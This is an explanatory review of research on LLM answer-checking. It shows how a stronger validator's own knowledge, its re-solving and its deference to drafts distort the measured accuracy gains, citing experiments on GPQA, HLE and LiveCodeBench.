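# How a stronger validator model's own knowledge inflates the measured gains of LLM answer-checking

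## How answer-checking works and how the validator's knowledge enters the score

In answer-checking, one large language model (LLM) answers a question and a second model examines the answer before it reaches the user. An LLM is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own. Often the first model is small and cheap and the second is larger and better. Developers use answer-checking for mathematics, computer code and questions about documents. To justify it, they score the first model alone on questions with known answers, score the two models together, and report the difference.

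The reasoner is the model whose answers are checked; papers also call it the solver, generator or student. The validator is the model that checks them, also called the verifier, reviewer, critic or judge. The draft is the reasoner's answer before the check, including any reasoning it wrote out. The validator may also receive evidence, which means a text, data or a reference answer to check the draft against. The measured gain is the accuracy after validation minus the reasoner's accuracy alone.

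Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia, and the reasoner drafts "Sydney". The validator receives the draft along with an encyclopaedia passage about Canberra, and replies "Canberra". The experimenter scores this as an error corrected by checking against evidence. But almost any large model would have given the same reply without the passage or the draft, because it has parametric knowledge of the answer. This is knowledge a model gained in training and can use even when the prompt (the text it receives) doesn't contain it. Knowledge leakage occurs when parametric knowledge produces a correction but the experimenter credits the evidence or the checking. In the plainest case, the validator is re-solving, which means answering the question itself instead of examining the draft. An evidence-supported correction, by contrast, is one the validator would not make without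 the evidence.

The conditions for leakage are common. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers often choose strong, closed-source frontier models as validators because they assume that a model that solves problems better also checks them better.

### What the validator may do to the draft

Systems differ in how much power they give the validator, and the power determines the route by which its knowledge reaches the final answer.

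The validator's own knowledge can enter the score most freely when the validator is allowed to rewrite the answer. In *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026), the validator received a multiple-choice question and a draft, with instructions to identify any errors and "then provide your own best answer". Its answer became the final one, and it did not have to use the draft, so it could answer from its own knowledge. The verifier prompt in *ODSA* (2026) combines checking and re-solving in a single instruction. The model gets a problem and a proposed answer with no working, and must try to refute the answer by substitution, counterexamples and boundary cases. If every attempt fails, the prompt still tells it to "solve the problem yourself to confirm". If an attempt succeeds, the model replies with its own corrected answer and no explanation, so a reader cannot tell whether the correction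 came from checking the proposed answer or from solving the problem afresh.

A validator that sends feedback leaves the writing to the reasoner. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) describes such a system for multi-hop questions, which require a model to join facts from several passages. The validator compares each reasoning step with the supplied passages and, when a step fails, returns a diagnosis and guidance for revising it. That guidance can include the validator's own knowledge. For example, "The passage does not support Sydney" only reports the result of a check, but "Sydney is only the largest city; think of the inland city built as the seat of government" gives the reasoner enough information to identify the answer.

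The most limited kind of validator can only accept or reject a draft. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had validators label each draft correct or incorrect, and in one experiment the reasoner kept producing new drafts, up to a limit of ten, until the validator accepted one. Although the validator returns only a yes or a no, over repeated attempts this can be enough to make its own answer the final one. Asked to check answers to a question about Australia's capital, a validator whose own answer is Canberra will reject Sydney, Melbourne and Perth and accept Canberra if the reasoner produces it. Unlike a validator that can rewrite drafts, it cannot supply an answer that the reasoner never produces.

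### Repairs, harms and a validator that never reads

A second pass can change the score in only two ways. A repair turns a wrong draft into a right final answer, and a harm turns a right draft into a wrong one. Let *a* be the accuracy of the drafts, *r* the share of wrong drafts that the validator repairs, and *h* the share of right drafts that it harms. Wrong drafts make up a fraction 1 − *a* of all questions, and the validator rescues a fraction *r* of them. Right drafts make up a fraction *a*, and the validator spoils a fraction *h* of those. Hence

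final accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

and the measured gain is (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives this identity for models that revise their own answers, and *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) contains an earlier version in terms of conditional probabilities. Since it only counts outcomes, it holds for any pair of models and any kind of check.

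Zhang's counts show how much the base rate *a* matters. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 230 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark correctly at first. When asked to revise, it repaired 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers (35%) and harmed 44 of its 230 right ones (19%), for a gain of 25.5 points. On the yes/no reading questions of the BoolQ benchmark, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35% of its wrong answers and harmed only 5% of its right ones, but its score fell by 1.1 points. Its first answers were right 89% of the time, so the 5% harm rate applied to many more answers than the 35% repair rate.

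The gain is zero when draft accuracy equals *r*/(*r* + *h*), which is about 65% for the small model's rates and 87% for the large one's. If the drafts are more accurate than that, the same reviser lowers accuracy. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same ratio for a single question, as the value that the probability of a right answer approaches over repeated rounds of revision if the two rates stay fixed.

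A validator can raise the score without checking any drafts. Suppose the reasoner gets 50% of 1,000 questions right, and the validator ignores its drafts and answers every question itself, getting 80% right independently of which ones the reasoner got right. The validator then turns 400 of the 500 wrong drafts into right answers and 100 of the 500 right drafts into wrong ones. The repair rate is 80%, the harm rate is 20%, and the final accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, a gain of 30 points.

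The final accuracy in such a system always equals the validator's own, whatever the reasoner does. Independence, though, is a simplification that makes the example easier to see through than a real case would be. Two models tend to find the same questions hard, so the validator's right answers will overlap with the reasoner's more than chance predicts. More overlap leaves the final accuracy alone and makes the validator look more careful:

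| Share of questions both models get right | Apparent repair rate | Apparent harm rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (independent) | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 45% | 70% | 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 0% | 80% |

In the bottom row, the validator can correctly answer every question the reasoner can, and others too. It fixes most mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, as an ideal reviewer would, but it does so without reading any drafts. A low harm rate is therefore weak evidence of checking. To detect this, we would need the validator's accuracy when it answers the questions alone, which a before-and-after comparison leaves out.

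### What a gain can be evidence for

People use a measured gain to support at least three claims, and each needs a different comparison. The system claim is that the two models together score higher than the reasoner alone. The difference between the scores before and after checking is enough to establish this, and in the example above that difference is 30 points.

The checking claim is that examining the draft contributed something. Testing it requires a comparison with the validator answering alone, which in the example shows that examining the draft contributed nothing. The evidence claim is that the corrections came from the supplied text or data. Testing it requires running the validator with and without the evidence. The validator's accuracy when it gets the question or claim but no evidence is the closed-book baseline. If the validator in the example had scored 84% with a set of passages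 and 80% without them, a paper could report a gain of 34 points from evidence-based checking, although the passages would account for only 4 of those points.

Checking is still plainly easier than solving for some problems. For example, multiplying two primes to confirm a factorisation takes a moment, while finding them may take years. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several other reasons why a second look might help even when the same model does both jobs, so that greater knowledge cannot be the cause. The checker may see several attempts side by side and notice where they disagree. It can also focus on a single claim, look up a source or do a calculation that the first attempt skipped, and follow procedures that people wrote after earlier failures. A stronger validator could do all of these things too, but its measured gain would also include the effect of what it already knew.

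Kwon and colleagues report that validating each step against the passages raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 points. When the reasoner checked its own steps, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%, so the outside validator contributed something beyond the passages and an instruction to check. The validator was a specially trained model of modest size, smaller than some of the reasoners it served, so superior general knowledge is a less obvious explanation for the gain than it would be with a frontier model. But the reasoner had the passages in every comparison, so the results show that the outside validator helped, not how many of its corrections would have survived without the passages.

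A developer can rightly count the validator's knowledge towards the system claim, because that knowledge is part of the system, the developer paid for it, and a user who gets the right answer has no reason to care whether it came from a passage or from training. This argument does not support the other two claims, and the difference has practical consequences.

Cost is the most immediate. In the worked example the system pays for a draft and then for a validator that reads the draft and answers the question anyway. Deleting the reasoner would give the same 80% for less money. Ning and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own results: on multiple-choice questions that mainly test knowledge, sending the question directly to the stronger model can work better than asking it to revise a weak draft. (The reasoner may still earn its keep if the system passes only some questions on to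 the expensive model, but then the design is a way of routing questions, and the developer should judge it as one.)

A developer also needs to know the source of the gain to decide what to improve. If the gain came from the evidence, better retrieval should raise the score further. If it came from close reading of the drafts, the developer might get more from drafts that set out their steps in a checkable form. If it came from the validator's memory, both efforts would be largely wasted, and a stronger model would help more. The validator's knowledge also makes comparisons between checking methods less reliable, because a poor method can beat a good one if its validator knows more.

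The questions the validator cannot answer itself matter most. A validator that re-solves questions has an advantage on a benchmark of well-known facts, but not on questions about a company's internal documents or last week's events. Suppose the validator from the example moves to a set of questions on which its own accuracy is 30%, while the reasoner, which has read the relevant files, still gets 50%. If the validator keeps overwriting drafts with its own answers, *r* falls to 0.3, *h* rises to 0.7, and the system's accuracy drops from 50% to 30%, a loss of 20 points where the benchmark showed a gain of 30. A validator that compared drafts with the files could still have helped.

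There is some evidence that verdicts do degrade in this way. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one model defend an answer through a series of small claims while another challenged those claims and then gave an accept-or-reject verdict. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answers that survived unrevised in their main experiment were right 84% of the time, about 30 percentage points more often than the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, acceptance by the weaker pairings no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and in some cases accepted answers were less likely to be right. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to validators that lacked the necessary domain knowledge. The validator in their main experiment was the smaller of the two models, so the study is evidence about how verdicts depend on knowledge,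 but it offers little evidence about how large a gain a stronger validator produces. Zhou and colleagues reported a compatible result, finding that replacing a weak validator with a strong one helped very little on the hardest problems.

### From self-correction to unequal pairs

Doubts about what a second pass contributes predate the interest in stronger validators. They began with self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer. Early reports were very positive, but two papers challenged them in October 2023.

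Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, concentrated on intrinsic self-correction, where the model gets no outside feedback. They noticed that some of the best earlier results had relied on the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When the correct answers were used this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without them, it fell to 38.1% after one round of self-correction. On GSM8K, accuracy was 75.9% at the start, 84.3% with the correct answers and 75.1% without them. The identity explains the difference, because a procedure that stops as soon as the draft is right never changes a right answer. Its harm rate is therefore zero, and its gain is (1 − *a*)*r*, which cannot be negative. Even random guessing among the remaining options would improve the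 score.

Huang and colleagues raised two further objections that also apply to pairs of unequal models. First, a poor initial prompt can exaggerate the gains from self-correction. On a task of writing sentences that include a list of required words, an earlier study reported that self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. With a clearer initial prompt, the model scored 81.8% without correction, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%. Second, comparisons should account for the number of responses each method uses. On GSM8K, debate among copies of a model scored 83.0% with nine responses per question, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

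*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports a still starker result for graph colouring. GPT-4 had to assign colours to the points of 100 small networks so that no two linked points matched, and it succeeded on 16. When it criticised its own answers over as many as fifteen rounds, it succeeded on 1. A correct colouring appeared during 40 of these runs, but GPT-4 as critic recognised none of them. When an error-free checking program replaced it as critic, success rose to nearly 40%. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong worked about as well as listing every mistake, and so did drawing fifteen separate answers and letting the program pick out a correct one. The gain therefore came from combining enough attempts with a checker that could recognise a right answer, and the content of the criticism contributed almost nothing.

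Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to checking. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or after large-scale training. They also argued that researchers had been mixing up separate questions: whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result beats other methods. On the second question, they held that if a system may consult a search engine during correction, it should also have been able to consult one while drafting, since otherwise the gain may only reflect an artificially weak first answer. One can apply the same standard to a stronger model used only for the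 second pass. Kamoi and colleagues mostly set aside pairs of different models, on the grounds that such pairs cannot show whether a model improves its own answers.

The verdict of 2023 is out of date as a general statement about LLMs. Models trained to reason at length do much of their checking before they give an answer. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found signs of self-checking in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that 22–35% of the self-corrections in reasoning models begin without any visible error, which rarely happens in standard models. Training can also improve checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*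 (2026), models that practised verifying their own solutions became much better at judging both their own solutions and those of other models.

Asking a model to revise its answer is still risky, at least for the open models that researchers have tested most. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that Zhang examined. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without extended reasoning made 342 answers worse and improved 233. The harm usually came from a criticism of something that had been right.

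Meanwhile, researchers tried using stronger models as critics. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, had GPT-4 explain to GPT-3.5 why its programs had failed their tests. GPT-3.5 then solved more problems than when it used its own explanations or simply wrote the same number of new programs. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, trained small models to revise their solutions. This produced notable gains when a validator based on GPT-4 decided which solutions needed revising, but the results were weaker when the small models decided for themselves. Lu and colleagues (2025) studied solvers and validators drawn from 37 models and proposed a measure called verifier gain to compare the pairings.

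Huang and colleagues had asked why a model able to correct its answer would not give the correct one in the first place. This is hard to explain when one model does both jobs, because both passes draw on the same training and any gain has to come from something about the second look. A stronger validator removes the safeguard of shared training, since it can correct an answer simply because it knows more. Ning and colleagues started from this possibility in 2026 and designed a four-condition experiment to measure how much of the gain it explains.

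## Experiments that replace the weaker model's draft

Ning and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied what the second model saw. They ran every question under four conditions, and the label of each condition also stands for its accuracy:

- *x*₁: the reasoner answers the question alone.
- *x*₂: the validator gets the question, the reasoner's draft and an instruction to review it. This is the ordinary pipeline.
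- *x*₃: the validator gets only the question, with the same prompt that the reasoner had.
- *x*₄: the validator gets the review instruction again, with an empty placeholder where the draft would be.

For multiple-choice questions, a real draft consists of two short reasons and an answer letter. The placeholder has the same layout, but its reasons are stock phrases such as "The reasoning pattern is generic and may not be relevant here." For programming problems, the placeholder is a stub of valid code that does nothing. The experimenters chose not to borrow a draft from another question because it might still contain something useful. Apart from the draft, the prompts for *x*₂ and *x*₄ are identical, and neither identifies which model wrote the text.

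The measured gain is *x*₂ − *x*₁. Adding and subtracting *x*₃ and *x*₄ splits it into three parts:

*x*₂ − *x*₁ = (*x*₃ − *x*₁) + (*x*₄ − *x*₃) + (*x*₂ − *x*₄)

Ning and colleagues call the three brackets re-solving, scaffold and content, in that order. Re-solving is how much better the validator does than the reasoner when each works alone. Scaffold is what the validator gains from being asked to review something, even an empty placeholder. Content is what the real draft adds to the placeholder, and it is negative if the draft misleads the validator.

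The equation is true whatever the four accuracies are, because the extra terms cancel. The re-solving term compares two models working alone, so it measures what the validator could contribute from its own ability. It doesn't show what the validator did when given a draft. Finding that out requires checking whether the validator gets the same questions right with and without the draft. The scaffold term combines the effects of two changes, a new instruction and a placeholder.

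### Results on multiple-choice questions

The experiment used two pairs of models. In pair 1, Gemini Flash Lite wrote the drafts and GPT-5-mini reviewed them. In pair 2, GPT-4o-mini wrote and Gemini Flash reviewed. The tests were the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 451 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and 1,054 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Accuracies are in percent and effects are in percentage points. Rounding causes small discrepancies.

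| Test and pair | *x*₁ reasoner alone | *x*₂ with draft | *x*₃ question only | *x*₄ with placeholder | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | 61.6 | 79.3 | 76.3 | 74.7 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | 33.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.4 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| HLE, pair 1 | 12.6 | 20.2 | 17.5 | 18.4 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| HLE, pair 2 | 11.3 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 39.9 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
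| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | 50.6 | 83.9 | 61.1 | 87.0 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | 28.5 | 78.1 | 43.1 | 86.0 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

On GPQA, Gemini Flash scored slightly higher without GPT-4o-mini's drafts (89.9%) than when it reviewed them (87.4%). A developer who compared only the scores before and after review would miss this and report that Gemini Flash raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 54 points. In pair 1, re-solving accounts for 14.6 of the 17.7 points gained. Results on HLE are similar. In pair 2 the validator alone beat the pipeline by about four points, and in pair 1 re-solving accounts for roughly two thirds of a small gain.

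Most of the gain in pair 2 comes from questions that GPT-4o-mini gets wrong and Gemini Flash gets right whether it sees the wrong draft, only the question, or the placeholder. The outcomes across the four conditions are wrong, right, right, right, a pattern that occurred on 104 of the 198 GPQA questions. A before-and-after comparison counts each of these as a repair, but the equation attributes the whole gain to re-solving, because the validator's answer is the same whatever it reads. On two other questions the outcomes were wrong, right, wrong, wrong. The equation attributes those gains to the draft's content, since only the real draft led to a right answer.

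Ning and colleagues published the counts for all sixteen possible patterns, which show that most repairs in both pairs were on questions the validator could answer anyway. In pair 2, 105 of the 110 repairs on GPQA were on questions that Gemini Flash also answered correctly from the question alone. In pair 1, the figure was 38 of 51.

The same counts allow a stricter test of whether the validator checks the draft. A validator that examines drafts should sometimes recognise a right answer it could not have found by itself. It should also keep its own right answer when the draft is wrong, though a validator that ignores the draft would do that too.

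| | GPQA, pair 1 | GPQA, pair 2 | HLE, pair 1 | HLE, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft right, validator alone wrong** | 16 | 2 | 42 | 29 |
| Right after reading the draft | 4 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| Right after reading the placeholder | 3 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| **Draft wrong, validator alone right** | 45 | 114 | 64 | 166 |
| Right after reading the draft | 38 | 105 | 44 | 119 |
| Right after reading the placeholder | 39 | 110 | 42 | 130 |

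In 89 cases, the reasoner had the right answer and the validator alone did not. The validator ended on the right answer in 23 of these when it was given the draft, and in 12 when it was given a placeholder with no reasoning. The correct drafts therefore helped in about one in eight of the cases where they could have. On HLE, GPT-5-mini was replacing the drafts with its own answers, including wrong ones. It changed 37 of Gemini Flash Lite's 57 right answers to wrong ones, and it also got 35 of those 37 questions wrong when it answered alone.

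This is good evidence of re-solving, but it comes from very short drafts. Two one-line reasons give a validator little to check, and some of the right answers must have been lucky guesses with poor reasons. A full worked solution might have done better.

### How precise the small effects are

Ning and colleagues left the models' sampling settings at their defaults, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. The resulting variation in scores is measurable because each model answered every test alone twice, once in each role. GPT-5-mini scored 76.3% on GPQA in one run and 77.3% in the other, with the same prompt. The largest difference across all twelve such repeats was 1.6 points. The scaffold effects on multiple-choice questions are about this size or smaller, so they could easily be noise.

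None of the four content effects on multiple-choice questions is statistically significant, but 198 questions are too few to show that an effect is zero. In pair 1 on GPQA, the validator answered 16 questions correctly only with the real draft and 7 only with the placeholder. Those counts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +9.3 points, and the upper end is more than half of the measured gain. In pair 2 the interval is about −6.7 to +0.6 points. The data are consistent with the drafts helping modestly in pair 1 and hurting modestly in pair 2.

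The comparison between the pipeline and the stronger model alone has the same weakness. In pair 2 on GPQA, the pipeline was right and Gemini Flash alone was wrong on 5 questions, and the reverse happened on 10. A split like that often occurs by chance. On HLE the counts were 33 and 52, which is close to the usual threshold for significance. The safer conclusion for pair 2 is that the drafts made no detectable contribution to the apparent improvement of 54 points.

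The GPQA counts suggest that the near-zero average does not hide large effects that cancel. Ning and colleagues suggest that it reflects drafts rescuing some answers and spoiling others, with the two effects mostly cancelling. Replacing the real draft with the placeholder changed the outcome on 23 questions in pair 1 and 14 in pair 2. Removing the placeholder and the review instruction changed it on 21 and 11. If the real drafts had strongly influenced the validator in both directions, the first two counts should have been much larger than the second two.

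The placeholder also ends with an answer letter from A to D, which a fixed formula picks from the text of the question. On a four-option question, the letter is right about a quarter of the time. If seeing a letter makes validators more likely to choose it, the placeholder lowers *x*₄ and makes real drafts look more useful than they are. The stronger models show little sign of this, since their scores with the placeholder are close to their scores with the question alone.

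A larger gap in the design is that the validator never received any evidence, whether a passage, a document or a reference answer, so every correction came from the draft, the instructions or the model's own ability. The experiment can therefore show that a validator is re-solving the problem, but not how it uses evidence. Testing that requires experiments that take the evidence away.

### Why an empty program helps

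The programming results look quite different. Re-solving contributes 10.5 and 14.6 points in the two pairs, and the scaffold contributes 25.9 and 42.9. GPT-5-mini solved 61.1% of the problems when asked directly and 87.0% when asked to improve a stub. Real drafts did significantly worse than the stub in both pairs. In pair 1, this gap grew with difficulty, from 0.6 points on easy problems to 3.4 on medium and 5.1 on hard ones.

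Ning and colleagues attribute the harm to anchoring, in which the validator stays too close to what it has been shown. A weak program contains many decisions about how to read the input and organise the code, and the validator edits within them when it would do better to start again. They suggest that an empty stub, which contains no such decisions, still turns the task into completing and tidying up a program.

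The blank stub contains no algorithm, yet a model that solves 87% of the problems with it solves only 61% without it. In pair 1, the weaker model solved 214 problems that GPT-5-mini failed when asked directly. Given the stub, GPT-5-mini solved 202 of them. In pair 2, Gemini Flash solved 103 of 104 such problems with the stub. Both models were evidently able to solve these problems, but something about the direct prompt lowered their scores.

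Formatting fixes could explain some of the measured gain. A grading program marks a correct algorithm as a failure if the code sits inside the wrong markers, never prints its result or lacks the expected wrapper. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded this problem in another experiment on LiveCodeBench, in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. In one case they inspected by hand, the reviewer turned a failing program into a passing one just by deleting the code fences, the marks that set off code from ordinary text. This counted as a repair even though the algorithm was already correct.

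Ning and colleagues' stub often carried the function name that the grader expected, so they tried a generic stub without it. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.0% to 86.4% in pair 1 and from 86.0% to 85.1% in pair 2, so the name does not explain the stub's effect. The review instruction could instead lead the model to clean up its output or to work more carefully. Sorting the failed programs into those that didn't run and those that ran but gave wrong results would do much to distinguish these two explanations.

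The answer affects how much of the gain counts as re-solving. If the direct prompt only produced badly formatted programs, *x*₃ understates what the validator can do alone, and most of the scaffold effect is also re-solving. Using *x*₄ instead of *x*₃ puts the validator's contribution without any real draft at 36.4 points in pair 1 and 57.5 in pair 2, more than the measured gains of 33.3 and 49.6. If the review instruction made the model more careful, the second stage has some value of its own. Under either explanation, the reasoner does nothing useful, because a developer could get a better score by replacing its drafts with a blank file.

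The benchmark uses problems published after the models' training ended, to reduce the chance that a model has seen the solutions. A validator that re-solves one of these problems is mostly using programming skill, whereas on a factual question it may just remember the answer. The four conditions cannot separate skill from memory, and both inflate the measured gain in the same way.

Xiang and colleagues' main results come from a cleaner comparison of direct and reviewed answers. They asked for every program in the same tagged format and used 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems on which all conditions produced a valid program. GPT-5.5 alone solved 71.6%, which rose by 18.1 points to 89.7% after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its programs. Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 91.4%, at $0.23 per problem against $0.44 for the pair. The two approaches differ by only two problems, so they are best treated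 as equally accurate, though Claude alone costs about half as much.

They also had each model review its own work. GPT-5.5 rose from 71.6% to 84.5%, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 91.4%. So 12.9 of the 18.1 points were available without a stronger model, and the validator's greater ability can account for at most the remaining 5.2 or so. A second pass over code helps when the first was hasty. The experimenters think this was true of GPT-5.5, which spent less than half as long on each problem as Claude did.

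### Reversing the roles

The weaker model's drafts added little on multiple-choice questions, but the method may not be sensitive enough to detect a useful draft. Ning and colleagues tested this by keeping the prompts the same and swapping the models, so that the stronger one wrote the drafts and the weaker one reviewed them.

Content effects appeared, as expected, when the weaker model reviewed the stronger model's drafts. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 34.3% alone, 30.8% with the placeholder and 57.6% with Gemini Flash's drafts, a content effect of 26.8 points. The effect was 14.6 points when Gemini Flash Lite reviewed GPT-5-mini's drafts. On HLE, it was 12.0 points in pair 2 and a non-significant 2.9 in pair 1, where only 18% of the stronger model's drafts were right. On LiveCodeBench, it was 25.1 and 3.2 points, both significant. The method can therefore detect useful drafts, which makes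 the small effects in the original direction more convincing.

The arbitrary answer letter in the placeholder may have exaggerated some of these numbers. All four scaffold effects for weak validators on multiple-choice questions are negative, by 0.7 to 5.1 points, which would fit with the letter sometimes misleading them, though none is significant on its own. Comparing the reviewed score with the question-only score avoids this problem. The effects on GPQA then shrink to 23.2 and 9.6 points, which are still large.

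Strong drafts helped the weak models do better than they would have done alone, but on multiple-choice questions the weak models still made the drafts worse. Gemini Flash's answers on GPQA were right 89.9% of the time before GPT-4o-mini reviewed them and 57.6% afterwards. The accuracy of GPT-5-mini's answers fell from 77.3% to 72.2%. The weak models improved the drafts only on code, by 5.1 and 7.9 points.

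A positive content effect also doesn't prove that the validator checked the draft, because it measures only whether the validator used the draft at all, whether by weighing its argument or copying its answer letter. GPT-4o-mini would have scored 89.9%, with a much larger content effect, if it had copied every draft without reading it. To establish that a validator checks drafts, one would want to see it keep good ones and reject bad ones more often than its own knowledge explains.

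### When validators follow the draft instead

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, also used the stronger model answering alone as a control, but on a much larger scale. They formed 48 pairs from 12 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each pair answered questions in one of four areas: mathematics, general knowledge, code or reasoning. Each model in a pair reviewed the other's answers, and a program graded every answer.

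When the stronger model reviewed the weaker model's answers, accuracy rose by 7.6 points on average but remained 3.1 points below what the stronger model scored alone. Only one of the 48 stronger validators significantly beat its own solo score. In the most extreme mathematics pair, Qwen3-8B's review of Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy by 33.2 points, but the result was still 6.4 points below Qwen3-8B's solo score.

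Zhang and Shrestha split the 7.6-point gain by which model was right when working alone. Questions that only the validator could answer contributed +8.4 points, questions that only the reasoner could answer contributed −1.8, and questions that both had got right or both wrong contributed +0.9. They conclude that nearly all of the gain is capability transfer, their term for a stronger reviewer supplying answers it could have given alone. They define transfer by outcomes, so a right answer that the validator reached by checking the draft still counts if it would also have reached that answer alone. This definition could make checking look rarer than it is, but it doesn't affect the comparison with the stronger model alone.

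The totals agree with those of Ning and colleagues, but the behaviour behind them is close to the opposite. In the earlier experiment, validators mostly overrode the drafts. Here they mostly followed them:

| | Ning and colleagues, multiple choice | Zhang and Shrestha, all areas |
|---|---|---|
| Only the validator is right alone: final answer right | 79% | 40% |
| Only the reasoner is right alone: final answer right | 26% | 76% |

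The left column pools the four multiple-choice results above, and the right column covers stronger models reviewing weaker ones. In an example from Zhang and Shrestha, Llama-3.1-8B had to count the primes up to 31, but its list stopped at 29. Qwen3-8B got the right answer when it worked alone. When it reviewed Llama's draft, it wrote down the correct limit of 31 but copied the list that stopped at 29 and gave the same wrong total.

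To show that the reasoner's wrong draft, rather than the second pass itself, made the validator drop right answers, Zhang and Shrestha used a control similar to the placeholder. They gave the validator its own earlier answer to review instead of the reasoner's. On a sample of mathematics questions that only the validator had answered correctly, it kept 467 of 468 right answers when reviewing its own work and 306 when reviewing the reasoner's. On knowledge questions, it kept 449 of 493 when reviewing its own work and 218 when reviewing the reasoner's.

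Their review prompt told the validator to retain a correct solution. Because this might encourage deference, they also tested a prompt that dropped the instruction and asked the validator to commit to its own answer first. Across four pairings, the validator kept 55% of the right answers that only it had under the new prompt, compared with 61% under the original.

A likelier reason for the contrast is extended reasoning. Zhang and Shrestha mostly switched it off, whereas GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash reason before answering by default. When they switched it on for Qwen3-8B, the model kept 93% of its right answers while reviewing the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, up from 77% without extended reasoning. It switched to Llama's answer in only 3 of the 18 cases where it lost a right answer. It still deferred to the stronger Qwen3-32B, losing 21 of 64 right answers and switching to Qwen3-32B's answer in 14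 of those cases. The drafts also differed, because Zhang and Shrestha's validators read full solutions instead of two short reasons. No experiment has varied the two factors together, so it is uncertain how much each contributes.

How much of the validator's knowledge leaks into the score depends on whether it overrides drafts or defers to them. If it overrides them, the pipeline scores about as well as the validator alone. If it defers, some of its knowledge doesn't affect the score, so the measured gain is smaller than the gap between the two models, though any remaining gain still comes mostly from the validator's own ability.

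The drafts did contain correct answers that the stronger model missed. In Zhang and Shrestha's pairs, at least one of the two models was right on 7.5 points more questions than the stronger model alone. Review recovered almost none of these answers. A small statistical program did better by looking at both models' independent answers, along with measures such as each model's confidence, and picking one. It beat the stronger model alone by 1.2 points and review by the stronger model by 4.2 points. Training the program requires questions with known answers, but so does finding out which model is stronger.

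Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, changed what the draft concluded. The second model had its own source material, such as retrieved passages or a database description, and also saw either the first model's message, a neutral placeholder, or a message with the conclusion reversed. In all eleven combinations of model and task tested this way, the second model's accuracy fell when a right conclusion was made wrong and rose when a wrong one was corrected. Of 2,667 questions that the second model could answer correctly from its own material, it got 297 (11%) wrong after seeing the first model's message. The experimenters examined 82 such cases, and in 77 of them the second model gave the same wrong answer as the message.

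A second attempt alone caused few such losses on a database task, where GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17 right answers when it saw the message on its second attempt and 2 when it did not. Together with the reversed conclusions, this is strong evidence that models respond to what a draft contains, even when they have better evidence themselves. The effect also occurs when the receiving model is stronger than the one that wrote the message. GPT-4o-mini wrote the messages in the main tests, and four of the five models that received them were newer and more capable, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5. Wrong messages lowered accuracy in all 25 combinations of receiving model and task.

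Wrong drafts can lower accuracy considerably on the same questions where Ning and colleagues found a content effect near zero. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected 132 fairly hard questions from GPQA Diamond, showed models an incorrect solution and told them to verify it first. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model, fell from 58.2% to 35.7%, and that of its smaller version fell from 47.0% to 16.9%. Marking the solution as incorrect in the prompt did not restore the original accuracy on most tasks. The best commercial models lost much less accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 94.2% to 90.4% on one set of competition mathematics problems and didn't change on another.

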